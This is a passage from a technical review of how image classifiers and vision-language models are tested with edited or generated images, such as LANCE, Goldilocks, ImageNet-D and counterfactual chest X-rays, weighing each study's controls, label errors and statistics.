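Prabhu and colleagues chose 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on context, such as the snow around a dog sled, and used 50 photographs from each. LANCE produced 781 edited images. The researchers also made control images by regenerating the photographs without edits, and a further set by replacing a random word in each caption. The table shows the percentage of images that each model classified correctly.

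| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.86 | 85.42 | 85.42 | 56.25 |
| Control images, no edit | 79.86 | 85.42 | 85.24 | 55.90 |
| Random word replaced | 78.81 | 81.91 | 85.79 | 50.13 |
| LANCE edits | 74.01 | 79.00 | 81.18 | 48.27 |

Changing the background affected the models' confidence most, followed by changing the type of picture. To find weaknesses in particular classes, the researchers grouped similar word changes and looked for the groups with the largest effect on confidence. This showed that ResNet-50 was sensitive to the breed of sled dogs. When schnauzers replaced the huskies in one photograph, the model no longer recognised the sled, perhaps because few schnauzers pulled sleds in its training images. Its confidence also fell sharply when another popular sled-dog breed replaced the huskies.

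In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) reran LANCE with newer classifiers and judged that its edits changed the images little. LANCE took 19.35 minutes per image, compared with 1.68 minutes for their own method.

### What the control images rule out

Inversion and regeneration by themselves barely reduce accuracy. ResNet-50 is as accurate on the control images as on the originals, and no other model loses more than 0.4 points. The drop in accuracy on the edited images must therefore come from something that happens only when the caption changes.

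The result could be due to the new dog breed or to an artefact of the edit. The generator only has to reproduce the original content to make a control image, but to replace a husky with a schnauzer it has to create new fur, legs and a harness, and it may do so badly. The control images had an FID of 13.6 and the edited images 55.4, where a lower score means closer to the originals. Some of that difference is intended, since a painting should not resemble a photograph.

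The images with a random word replaced are a better check for artefacts, because the generator had to add new content to them too. Their FID was 51.6, almost as high as that of the LANCE edits. ResNet-50 lost 1.0 point on them and 5.8 on the LANCE edits, so artefacts probably don't explain most of its loss on the LANCE edits. The evidence is much weaker for CLIP, which lost 6.1 points on the random-word images and 8.0 on the LANCE edits. Replacing a random word can also change something important in the image, so this isn't a perfect control either.

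Wrong labels are another possible cause. Fifteen people outside the project rated 50 edited images, ten for each type of edit. They gave an average of 4.2 out of 5 for realism and 3.7 for how well the image showed the requested change. They judged the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. If the other 5% no longer show the labelled object, and ResNet-50 would normally have classified 80% of them correctly, wrong labels could account for up to 4 of the 5.8 points. Background edits affected the models most, but they also had the lowest rating for showing the requested change, at 3.3, because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region.

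The comparison also uses overall accuracy on each set of images instead of pairing each edited image with its source. The 79.86% fits 460 correct answers out of 576, and the 74.01% fits 578 out of 781. LANCE produced many more edits for some classes, such as "swimming cap", than for others, such as "hockey puck". Edited swimming caps were also among the hardest images for all the models, so part of the fall may reflect a different mix of classes. Comparing each edited image with its own source would avoid this problem.

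None of this shows that the dog-sled finding is wrong. Prabhu and colleagues had support from another dataset for their finding that ResNet-50 uses background colour to recognise howler monkeys, but not for the dog-sled finding. A few dozen real photographs of sleds pulled by unusual breeds would be a good test.

### Generating new pictures of the same kind of object

In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) compared their results with real photographs, but only on a very small scale. Their method generates new images instead of editing a source image. The new images should look as if they came from the original dataset, apart from one chosen difference. The results therefore concern a class of images, such as plates on grass, rather than the effect of changing one particular photograph.

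An ordinary prompt may not produce the right kind of object. If a dataset contains only certain breeds of dog, prompting a diffusion model with "a dog" may produce others. Vendrow and colleagues therefore use textual inversion to add a new word for each class to the model's vocabulary. They keep the model's weights fixed and search for the word embedding that best helps it denoise the class's training images. They learned 1,000 such words for ImageNet, for use in prompts such as "a photo of a [new word] in the grass".

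Their main example shows that an ordinary prompt can mislead. When they asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", a ResNet-50 recognised only 2% of the results as plates. When they used the learned word for ImageNet's plates instead, accuracy was 75% with grass and 90% without it. The results differed because plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, while almost all the plates Stable Diffusion drew from the ordinary prompt were empty. When the researchers used the learned word to generate empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%.

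They then photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in grass, and presented the model's answers as confirmation that the plate's emptiness, not the grass, causes the failure. The dog-sled finding lacks this kind of check. But the plate test covers only one object in a few pictures, so it supports the explanation but doesn't show that accuracy on real plates would be 75% or 6%.

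Vendrow and colleagues also tested many classifiers on 23 kinds of change. They compared each set of changed images with generated images without the change, so any general effect of synthesis should appear in both sets. On average, studio lighting lowered accuracy about as much as placing objects in water. Classifiers that did better on the unchanged images also tended to do better on the water images, but this relationship was much weaker for studio lighting. An ordinary accuracy score would therefore be a poor guide to which classifier works best in unusual light.

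The images had to pass two CLIP filters, one for the object and one for the change. The researchers set the object threshold so that 20% of real ImageNet photographs would fail it. Separately, crowd workers picked out the intended object and the intended change more often in the generated images than in images from a Bing search, and the filters improved both results. The filters kept 92.6% of images without a particular change, but only 80.3% of those in grass, 48.3% of those in rain and 29.9% of those that added a person. The researchers left out any class with fewer than five remaining images. The reported accuracy therefore covers only the combinations that the generator can draw and CLIP can recognise, which may well be the more familiar ones.

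### Moving the object and changing the background

For *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited photographs without using captions or learned words. They started with 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals, each with an existing outline of the animal, and made 11 versions of each photograph, 47,872 in all. To change an animal's size or position, they cut it out, filled the hole by inpainting, rescaled or moved the animal, and used a diffusion model to blend it into the scene. Because the animal's pixels come from the photograph, the label is less likely to change than in a caption edit.

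For backgrounds, they steered the diffusion model with a measure of complexity:

L_c = Σ |A(F(x))|

The Fourier transform F breaks the image x into patterns from coarse to fine, and A gives the strength of each pattern. The sum is larger for busier images. A positive λ makes the background busier, and a negative λ makes it plainer. The control images had noise added and removed with λ = 0.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three of the models lost. On the original photographs, ResNet-50 scored 92.69%, ConvNeXt-B scored 96.42%, and CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet labels, scored 80.01%.

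| Change | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no edit | 1.97 | 0.69 | 4.88 |
| Plainer background | 7.30 | 3.75 | 11.56 |
| Busier background | 13.35 | 4.86 | 15.28 |
| Animal as large as possible | 2.71 | 0.99 | 3.33 |
| Animal shrunk to 5% of the image | 21.26 | 9.47 | 25.31 |
| Shrunken animal moved at random | 26.46 | 12.40 | 28.87 |

Li and colleagues call the loss on the control images negligible compared with the effect of the edits. That is reasonable for ResNet-50, but for CLIP the loss on the control images is almost a third of the loss on images with busier backgrounds.

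Accuracy fell even when the background became plainer, although the researchers had expected this to make animals easier to see. ConvNeXt-B lost 3.75 points with a plainer background and 4.86 with a busier one. Only about 1 point can be attributed to the difference in complexity. Most of the loss seems to come from changing the background at all, either because the model relied on the original or because the alteration left artefacts.

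The results for size are more convincing. Enlarging an animal requires the same cutting, filling and blending as shrinking it, but lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only 2.71 points, compared with 21.26 for shrinking. The editing itself therefore probably does little harm, although a larger animal also hides more of the repaired background. The effect of position is smaller than the 26.46-point drop suggests, because Li and colleagues moved only animals that they had already shrunk to 5% of the image. Moving them lowered accuracy by 5.2 points more than shrinking alone.

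Models designed to be robust to other changes did not always do better. A ResNet-50 trained on images in altered artistic styles handles the corruptions in ImageNet-C better than the standard version does. But it lost 24.23 points when the animals were made smaller in the image, compared with 21.26 for the standard version. Training against adversarial examples also made the losses larger.

Li and colleagues judged realism by statistical similarity to ImageNet and did not photograph real versions of the edited scenes. Their evidence from real images is indirect. After finding that ResNet-50 was sensitive to backgrounds, they retrained it with randomly replaced backgrounds, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 77.48% to 79.00%. The gain suggests that the sensitivity was a real weakness, but varied training images often help a classifier anyway.

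### Changes that nobody asked for

An image editor may alter an object's surroundings even when it is given the object's outline. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, call this "edits leakage". It is especially harmful in semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, because the tester wants to reuse the original labels. They use the outline to steer the attention maps during editing and then filter out poor images. They also use a separate segmentation model to exclude damaged regions from the scoring, which may also remove some genuine failures. Among the 13 segmentation models they tested, newer ones that accept any class name and were trained on far more data were no more robust to changes in size and position than conventional ones.

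An outline does not help when the unwanted change is to the object itself. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator made the person muscular and changed their apparent sex. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race. The researchers inspected all 781 images for such problems and removed eight.

Newer editors still change features that the instruction doesn't mention. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent open editors on 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven races, two sexes and six age groups. The 20 instructions asked for changes such as making the person a doctor, a cleaner or a wheelchair user, and never mentioned race, skin colour or sex. Two AI models compared the 5,040 results with the originals and found lighter skin in 62% to 71% of the edited images, depending on the editor.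 The share was 72% to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people and 44% for portraits of white people. Apparent race changed in 14% of the edited portraits of Indian people and 1% of those of white people.

People who rated a sample of the images saw smaller changes than the AI models did. On a scale where 3 means no change in skin tone, the AI models gave the editor FLUX.2-dev an average of 3.64 and people gave it 3.22. The human raters did confirm that the effect differed by race. This racial difference is worse for a tester than a uniform error, because a classifier that performs worse on edited portraits of Indian people may be reacting to a larger unwanted change in those images.

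Such correlations motivated an earlier study of face analysis. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) note that sex classifiers tested on real photographs of parliamentarians had the highest error rates for women with dark skin. But almost no light-skinned women in those photographs had short hair. Hair length was therefore correlated with skin colour, and either could have caused the errors.

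To separate the effects of skin colour, hair length, age and other attributes, the researchers generated faces with a GAN and asked people to rate each attribute. They used the ratings to find the direction in the GAN's latent space that changed each attribute, then adjusted the directions to reduce their overlap. This let them produce grids of matched faces, with hair length varying along one side and skin colour along the other. The generator might still change several attributes together, so people also rated the finished faces, and the researchers corrected for the remaining correlations in their analysis. The errors of the two classifiers tested depended on sex, hair length, age and facial hair. A traditional test of the same kind of classifier had linked errors to sex and skin colour.

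This method requires a lot of human labour. A follow-up on face recognition, *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), used 555,000 human judgements for 10,200 synthetic faces. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) takes a less laborious approach, editing only the face in a real photograph to change the person's apparent race or sex. This keeps clothes, pose and background fixed but can produce a face that doesn't match the body, so the study also compares results for matching and mismatched images.

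### Newer editors and newer models

Much of the recent work tests vision-language models, often with edits meant to change the correct answer. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. With the original and altered images side by side, GPT-5 was right in 86.3% of cases for industrial images but only 26.7% for counting, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 75.7% and 28.5%. Without the original, GPT-5's accuracy at counting was about 15%. A model can recognise most changes of one kind and miss most of another, which an average over all edits would hide.

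The choice of tools can also affect the score. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) has a model explain its answer, edits the features mentioned in the explanation, and checks whether the model's new response is consistent with its earlier one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the editing instructions, one consistency score was 0.674 with one image editor and 0.657 with another. The score was 0.584 when Qwen3-235B wrote the instructions for the second editor. The margins of error overlap, but a tester comparing two models should use the same tools for both.

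The 2026 version of that study, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, adds an automatic check for unwanted changes. A detector and a segmentation model outline the region that the edit should affect, and the image passes only if it has changed enough inside the outline and very little outside it. This check cannot work for fog or nightfall, which should change the whole picture. *EviSafe* (2026) found whole-scene edits less reliable than edits to text, objects or their immediate surroundings.

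Control images remain useful with commercial editors, whose noise and attention maps the tester cannot access. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses Gemini to reproduce existing images without changes. The study also accepted as usable 80 of 158 altered images in which an object should face a different way, and 110 of 302 in which the number of something should change. Some of the rejected images were merely ambiguous or of poor quality, but the study suggests that generators also tend to produce familiar arrangements. Most edits succeeded in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, where a language model had first picked a single local change that the editor should be able to make.

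## Experiments that search for images a model gets wrong

In most of the experiments so far, the tester chose a change and then measured its effect. In a search, a program tries many changes and keeps the ones that make the model fail. This finds failures faster, but accuracy on images chosen for their difficulty does not show how often a model fails. A program that looks for errors will also collect images with wrong labels.

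### Steering the generator with a classifier

The gradient of a classifier shows which small change to an image would most increase the probability of a given class. A diffusion model removes noise in steps, so researchers can push the image toward that class at every step. They call the results diffusion visual counterfactuals. In *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023) applied the technique to photographs of the retina. They altered photographs of healthy eyes to show diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels, and photographs of diseased eyes to look healthy.

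At step t, the diffusion model predicts a mean μ_θ and a spread Σ_θ for the next, slightly cleaner image. The researchers shift the mean to

μ_t = μ_θ + Σ_θ · ‖μ_θ‖ · (λ_c · g_c/‖g_c‖ − λ_d · g_d/‖g_d‖)

where g_c is the gradient of the log-probability of the desired class and g_d is the gradient of the distance from the original photograph. The weights λ_c and λ_d set the balance between reaching the class and staying close to the photograph. With λ_d at 0.7, 27% of the edits meant to make a diseased eye healthy failed to change the classifier's answer. At 0.3 only 6% failed, but at 0.2 the edits also altered the pattern of blood vessels.

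An ordinary classifier guides such edits poorly because its gradient often points towards the faint patterns of an adversarial example. When the researchers used one and kept the edits small, the lesions it added to healthy eyes were hardly visible.

An adversarially robust classifier works better. Its training loss includes a penalty for the largest change in output that any small distortion of the image can cause. This makes it rely less on faint patterns, so its gradient points towards visible features such as haemorrhages. But its balanced accuracy, which gives healthy and diseased eyes equal weight, was 74.4%, compared with 80.7% for the ordinary classifier. As a compromise, the researchers used the robust classifier's gradient but kept its direction within 30 degrees of the ordinary classifier's.

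In the journal version of the study, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) report two tests with experts. In the first, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick out the edited photograph from a set of three. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. When the edits came from an older method without a diffusion model, the ophthalmologists succeeded 90.4% of the time. In the second test, five ophthalmologists graded photographs for disease and correctly graded 81% of the real ones and 78% of the edited ones. However, these edited photographs were ones that most participants in the first test had taken for real, so the 78% describes the best edits rather than typical ones.

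The method did worst on the rarest stages of the disease. The main training set of 46,921 photographs contained only 238 of the severe stage and 242 of the most advanced one. When the target was either of these stages, the generator usually produced a few scattered haemorrhages and left out most other signs. The classifier gave these images less than a 25% probability of showing the target stage, compared with at least 85% for edits to the healthy, mild and moderate classes. Ilanchezian and colleagues think the shortage of training images is the likely cause, although their settings may also have favoured small changes.

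### When a changed answer is a mistake

An edit that changes a classifier's prediction reveals a mistake only if the correct label stays the same. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a "teacher", a person or another model, checks whether the feature that defines the class has changed. In the paper's example, a classifier has to recognise blond hair, but few of the blond people in its training data are men. When the method edits an image of a blond woman so that the classifier no longer predicts "blond", the result may be a blond man. The hair is still blond, so the classifier must have been relying partly on the person's sex. The researchers add the edited image to the training data with its original label.

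Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, in *DiG-IN*, look for mistakes by comparing two classifiers. They search for an image x that maximises

p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

where p_f and p_g are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to class y. The search does not alter pixels directly. It adjusts the starting noise and the text embeddings that the diffusion model receives, using gradients traced back through the entire generation process. The results therefore tend to look natural even without a robust classifier. When the researchers used the same approach to edit photographs from one class to another, people rated 76.0% of the edits realistic, compared with 40.4% for diffusion visual counterfactuals.

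The search found several errors in a version of CLIP that classifies images by comparing them with class names. The model labelled waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". The researchers then retrieved real pictures of these objects from the web, and CLIP made the same errors on the examples they show. They also found that CLIP labels 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts "steel arch bridge". This is especially good evidence because it is an error rate on real photographs that nobody had chosen for being hard.

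### The Goldilocks method

The Goldilocks method, which Sivakumar and colleagues published in November 2026, searches over captions and needs no gradients. Its name refers to images that differ from ordinary test images more than adversarial examples do, but less than sketches or cartoons. The method has seven steps:

1. Start with a caption that contains the correct label, such as "a photo of a dragonfly".
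2. Have a language model, GPT-6 Luna, write ten variations. Each adds another object, changes the appearance of the labelled object or changes the setting.
3. Discard any caption with a perplexity of 80 or more.
4. Generate one image from each remaining caption with the diffusion model SDXL.
5. Discard any image in which an object detector, OWL-ViT, cannot find the labelled object.
6. Show the remaining images to a surrogate model, which stands in for the models to be tested later, and choose the image with the highest loss.
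7. Use that image's caption as the new starting point, keep its edit, and repeat until the caption contains three edits.

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, in this case Llama 3.1-8B. For a caption of n words or word fragments w_1 to w_n, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}))

A value of 80 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely words.

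For classification, the method uses only a photograph's label. Two different photographs of dragonflies lead to the same starting caption, so the results are not strictly counterfactual test images. For visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture, the method starts from a caption of the actual photograph. The researchers kept only questions whose answer was a physical object, so that the detector could check that the object was still there.

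Average accuracy fell by about 45% in classification and about 23% in visual question answering. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of four ImageNet classifiers with three image generators.

| Image generator | One edit | Two edits | Three edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 77.0 | 49.5 | 24.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69.3 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
| PixArt-Σ | 61.3 | 40.5 | 21.3 |

Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that the results do not depend on the choice of tools. That is roughly true after three edits, but after one edit the choice of generator changes the result by 15.7 points. In a separate comparison of language models for the perplexity filter, accuracy after three edits with Llama, the usual choice, was 31.6% instead of 24.0%, possibly because the two comparisons used different samples of images.

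As a control, the researchers generated images from the unedited captions. Accuracy fell by no more than 1% and sometimes rose, so synthesis alone does not explain the large drops. But, as with LANCE, the control images are easier to generate than the edited ones, and the researchers did not select them for difficulty. A closer control would generate several images from each unedited caption and keep the hardest.

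The failures also transfer between models. Images chosen with ResNet-50 as the surrogate lowered the accuracy of all eight other classifiers, and the results were similar with five other surrogates. The difficulty is therefore not specific to ResNet-50, but some of the images may still be unfair tests. If an image labeled "dragonfly" contains no dragonfly, for example, every good classifier will be scored as wrong.

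Some images may be unfair tests even though they contain the labelled object. Adding a hot-air balloon was the edit that all six surrogates most often agreed was hardest. It lowered the accuracy of three other models by 11.9 points compared with other edits of the same source. But ImageNet has a class for balloons and the test accepts only one answer per image, so a classifier that answers "balloon" for a picture of a dragonfly and a balloon is marked wrong for naming an object that is there. Adding an object also lowered accuracy more than changing the setting or the labelled object's appearance did. Visual question answering largely avoids this problem because the question specifies what to name, and accuracy fell much less on that task.

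### Wrong labels among the hardest images

To check the detector, seven people examined 699 generated images and reported whether each contained the labelled object. The researchers generated these images without the detector and sampled them evenly from the three depths. The detector agreed with the people on 521 images, rejected 99 that contained the object, and passed 79 that did not.

The main text reports this as a recall of 84%, but the supplement calls the same figure precision, which is almost certainly correct. Recall is the share of images containing the object that the detector passes, and precision is the share of passed images that contain the object. If the precision is 84%, the detector correctly passed about 415 images and correctly rejected about 106, which gives a recall of 81%. If the recall were 84%, the detector would have correctly passed about 520 images but correctly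 rejected only one of the 80 that lacked the object. A precision of 84% means that about 16% of the images that pass the check lack the labelled object.

Choosing the hardest image can increase this share. As an illustration, suppose that each of five candidates has an independent 16% chance of being invalid, and that an invalid image always has the highest loss. The chance of choosing an invalid image is then

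1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58

Five candidates per photograph is realistic, since 9,950 ImageNet photographs yielded 54,008 images with one edit each. But 58% is an upper limit under these assumptions rather than an estimate. Some valid images will be harder than the invalid ones, and candidates with similar captions may succeed or fail together.

The measured accuracy also limits the share of images that can be invalid. After one edit, the classifiers labeled 77.0% of the SDXL images correctly. They would rarely give the "correct" label if the object were missing, so not much more than 23% of those images can be invalid. After three edits, accuracy was 24.0%, so the share could be far higher. People could settle the question by checking a few hundred of the images that the search chose.

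### Is a dragonfly among planets a rare case?

In the paper's main example, the search ends with a dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup against a blurred pond, "surrounded by tiny orbiting planets". A dragonfly might well land on a teacup, but the planets make the complete scene impossible, so it is not part of the long tail. It may show whether a classifier can ignore strange clutter, which is different from whether it can handle rare scenes that do occur.

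The perplexity filter cannot reliably exclude impossible scenes, because it scores a caption's wording and not whether the scene could happen. It may pass a fluent description of something impossible and reject an accurate description of a rare industrial accident because the words are unusual. Replacing Llama with either of two other language models changed average accuracy by less than one point at every depth, so the results don't depend much on which model scores the captions. This doesn't show that any of the models removes impossible scenes.

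The instructions to GPT-6 Luna also change after the first edit. They initially specify edits that are "unusual yet physically plausible", but later specify a "highly distinct element" to distract from the scene and no longer mention plausibility. The images with one edit are therefore the most relevant to rare cases, and accuracy fell least on them.

### Choosing from a pool of generated images

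*ImageNet-D* shows the effect of selection especially clearly, because Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy before selecting any images. They used Stable Diffusion to generate objects from 113 categories with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. One prompt was for a backpack in a wheat field. Most of the unusual combinations were easy for a CLIP model, which correctly classified between 94% and 96% of the images, depending on the type of variation, compared with 74.64% of real ImageNet photographs.

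The researchers then kept only images that four surrogate models, including the same CLIP model, all got wrong. After people checked the images, 4,835 remained. ResNet-101, which was not a surrogate, scored 12.64% on them, compared with 67.66% on ImageNet. The largest drop for any model was about 60 points. MiniGPT-4, a vision-language model, lost only 16.81 points, but it had to choose between two answers, one of which was correct.

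These scores show that different models share many failures. They do not mean that ResNet-101 fails on 87% of objects in unusual places, because the researchers had removed most of the images that models classify correctly. Estimating a failure rate would require a sample from the unfiltered pool and a way to relate that pool to the real world.

People checked the ImageNet-D images after selection, unlike in the Goldilocks audit. Graduate students went through the images first, and 679 online workers then assessed them, with 91.09% agreement. The standard was fairly lenient, since workers could accept an image if they recognised the labelled object or if the object could serve the same purpose. Sivakumar and colleagues report that classifiers averaged 19.69% accuracy on ImageNet-D and 11.77% on Goldilocks images from the same classes with three edits. They present this as evidence that Goldilocks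 is the harder test, but some of the difference could come from wrong labels that nobody removed.

### Searching for groups instead of single images

A single failure may be a fluke of one generated image. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) therefore search for descriptions that repeatedly cause failures. In their method, PromptAttack, experts first list the features that may vary and the possible values of each. A diffusion model then generates many images for each combination of values.

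The number of combinations grows quickly. Five features with six values each, for example, give 7,776. PromptAttack can instead test a smaller set in which every pair of values, or every group of three, appears at least once. Covering all pairs in this example takes at least 36 combinations and probably a few more. But the smaller set can miss a failure that occurs only when four particular values coincide.

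The method ranks each group by the median loss over its images:

R(z) ≈ median of L(f(x_i), y) over the images x_i generated for group z

Using a group's median loss makes the search much less vulnerable to wrong labels than using the highest loss. If 16% of a group's images are invalid, the highest loss may well come from one of them, but the median will still lie within the range of the valid images' losses. The median fails only when the generator gets most of a group wrong, which is most likely for the strangest combinations.

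Metzen and colleagues tested the method on a CLIP classifier with known errors, which it identified accurately. They then applied it to ordinary ImageNet classifiers. All of them recognised most minivans in a baseline group of images, but each had its own weakness among the rarer groups. VGG16 mistook one kind of minivan for a snowplough unusually often, while ResNet-50 mistook another for a police van. Since each group has a description in words, a tester could look for real photographs that match it. But the method cannot find a weakness that involves a feature missing from the experts' list. DiG-IN has no such list and can search any image its generator can produce, but someone then has to work out what the images it finds have in common.

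### Making the classifier fail without changing the label

The easiest way to stop a classifier from answering "cat" is to draw something that is no longer a cat. Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, show examples of this in two earlier methods, including a supposed cat that looks more like a tiger. Their own method, RiskyDiff, which they presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, steers each denoising step towards a higher value of

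S = ℓ(f(x̂), y) + λ · h(x̂) · y_text

Here x̂ is a rough estimate of the finished image, and ℓ is the classifier's loss for the intended label y. The first term pushes the classifier towards a mistake. The second compares CLIP's vector for the image, h(x̂), with its vector for the category name, y_text, and is meant to keep the object recognisable. The generator also receives an image vector typical of the category. A small network screens these vectors in advance and keeps those it predicts will lead the classifier to make a mistake.

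ResNet-50 misclassified 71.5% of the ImageNet-style images that RiskyDiff made for it. A different kind of model, ViT-B/16, misclassified 39.0% of the same images, so much of the difficulty was specific to ResNet-50.

The main evidence that the labels are correct is indirect. If many were wrong, adding the images to the training data should lower accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, adding them raised ResNet-50's accuracy on real test images from 78.4% to 79.7%. But adding images made by the same generator without any search raised it to 79.4%, so most of the gain may have come from having more images.

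A second experiment gives better support. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on artworks and tested it on photographs, cartoons and sketches. Adding RiskyDiff's images to the training data raised accuracy from 77.7% to 81.4%, while adding ordinary generated images lowered it to 74.4%. The difficult images evidently helped, but a classifier can benefit from training data with some wrong labels, so this doesn't show that the labels are accurate enough for a test.

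### Do repairs help with real rare cases?

If generated images capture a real weakness, training on them should reduce errors on real examples of the same kind. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SafeFix* on groups of images that were rare and that the classifier labeled less accurately than average. They found these groups in real validation photographs, so the experiment tests the repair but not whether synthetic images can be used to find failures. For the repair, they edited training photographs to show the rare feature, used a vision-language model to discard failed edits, and retrained the classifier.

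One task was to recognise whether a person was wearing lipstick. Only about 3% of the photographs showed people with red hair, and the classifier was slightly less accurate on them. After the researchers added 10,000 edited images, it classified 567 of 621 red-haired people correctly, up from 559. At an accuracy of about 90%, the count in a sample of that size typically varies by around seven through chance alone. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points for red-haired people and 1.0 for everyone, so there is little sign that the edited images helped the rare group in particular.

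The gains look larger in a test with ten kinds of object, but the groups were small. Accuracy on fabric objects rose from 65.85% to 75.61%, which fits an increase from 27 to 31 correct out of 41. For pink objects it rose from 69.90% to 74.76%, or from about 72 to 77 out of 103.

The researchers also used the same validation photographs to choose the groups and to measure their improvement. A group that scored badly partly by chance in one training run will tend to score higher after retraining, even if the edited images do nothing. Repeating the training several times with and without the edited images, and scoring every version on new photographs, would show whether the images caused the improvement.

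One comparison suggests that it matters which group the extra images show. A CLIP model was weak on people with yellow hair, and adding edited images of them raised its accuracy on that group by 5.14 points. Red-haired people were also rare, but the model was not unusually inaccurate on them, and adding edited images of them lowered its accuracy on that group by 0.81 points.

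## Medical studies that compare synthetic shifts with real ones

The most direct way to check a synthetic test is to test the same model on real images of the same situation and see whether its score changes by the same amount. Few photographs exist of fallen trees on roads, but hospitals hold large archives of scans from different machines, often with the patient's age and recorded sex. Stammel and colleagues used two such archives to compare synthetic changes of scanner and sex with real ones. Results on the synthetic images usually predicted whether a classifier would do better or worse on the real ones. They were less reliable for predicting the size of the change, or which of several similar classifiers would perform best on scans from a different machine.

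### Matching synthetic and real patients

The main experiments used PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays. Stammel and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pneumonia from the images of a single manufacturer, Philips or IDC, or of a single recorded sex. They then tested each classifier on three sets of new images:

- real images from its own training group
- counterfactual versions of such images, with the scanner or recorded sex changed
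- real images from the other group

The researchers generated counterfactual images with a deep structural causal model. They used the change in score between the original and counterfactual images to predict the change between the original images and real images from the other group, then compared the two changes.

The researchers scored classifiers by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when images with pneumonia rank above the rest. A classifier that guesses at random scores roughly the share of images that show pneumonia. This share was about 2% for one manufacturer and 6% for the other, so scores could differ even if the scanner had no effect. To make the real groups comparable, the researchers drew the largest subset of the other group that matched the original group's mix of diagnoses and ages. They gave the counterfactual set the same size and share of pneumonia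 images.

After matching, 153 of the 2,542 real IDC images showed pneumonia, as did 121 of the 6,179 Philips images. These pneumonia counts are small enough for chance to affect the scores. The groups may also differ in ways the researchers did not match for, such as pneumonia severity.

The real and counterfactual sets show different patients, so the study tests predictions about groups, not individuals. Two generators that produce different counterfactuals for every scan, like the shift and flip models of brightness, could do equally well on this test.

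For comparison, the researchers also applied five simple changes to the original images: gamma correction (which alters mid-tones), higher contrast, higher brightness, sharpening and blur. They trained each of three classifier designs three times per group, which gave 18 classifiers for each shift studied alone and 36 for the combined shift in scanner and sex.

### How well the predictions matched

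The table compares the predicted and real changes in performance. A correlation of 1 means that the two lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. Kendall's τ measures how closely the rankings of the classifiers by predicted and real change agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. The last column shows how often the counterfactual test correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall.

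| Change | Correlation, counterfactual | Correlation, best simple change | τ, counterfactual | τ, best simple change | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 100% |
| Chest X-ray: recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | at most 0.36 | 83% |
| Chest X-ray: both | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 100% |
| Mammogram: scanner | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | not given | 96% |

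Stammel and colleagues used nine classifiers that sort mammograms into four categories of breast density. They trained the classifiers on images from one scanner, the Selenia Dimensions, and tested them on images from three others. The counterfactual images underestimated the real changes, especially for the Senograph 2000D.

Predicted changes can be the wrong size even when the correlation is high, so the researchers also measured the average error of each prediction. The error is in average precision for chest X-rays and in AUC for mammograms. AUC measures how well a classifier separates the categories.

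| Target group | Error, counterfactual | Error, best simple change |
|---|---|---|
| Philips X-rays | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| IDC X-rays | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Male patients | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Female patients | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Senograph 2000D mammograms | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Lorad Selenia mammograms | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Clearview CSm mammograms | 0.003 | 0.013 |

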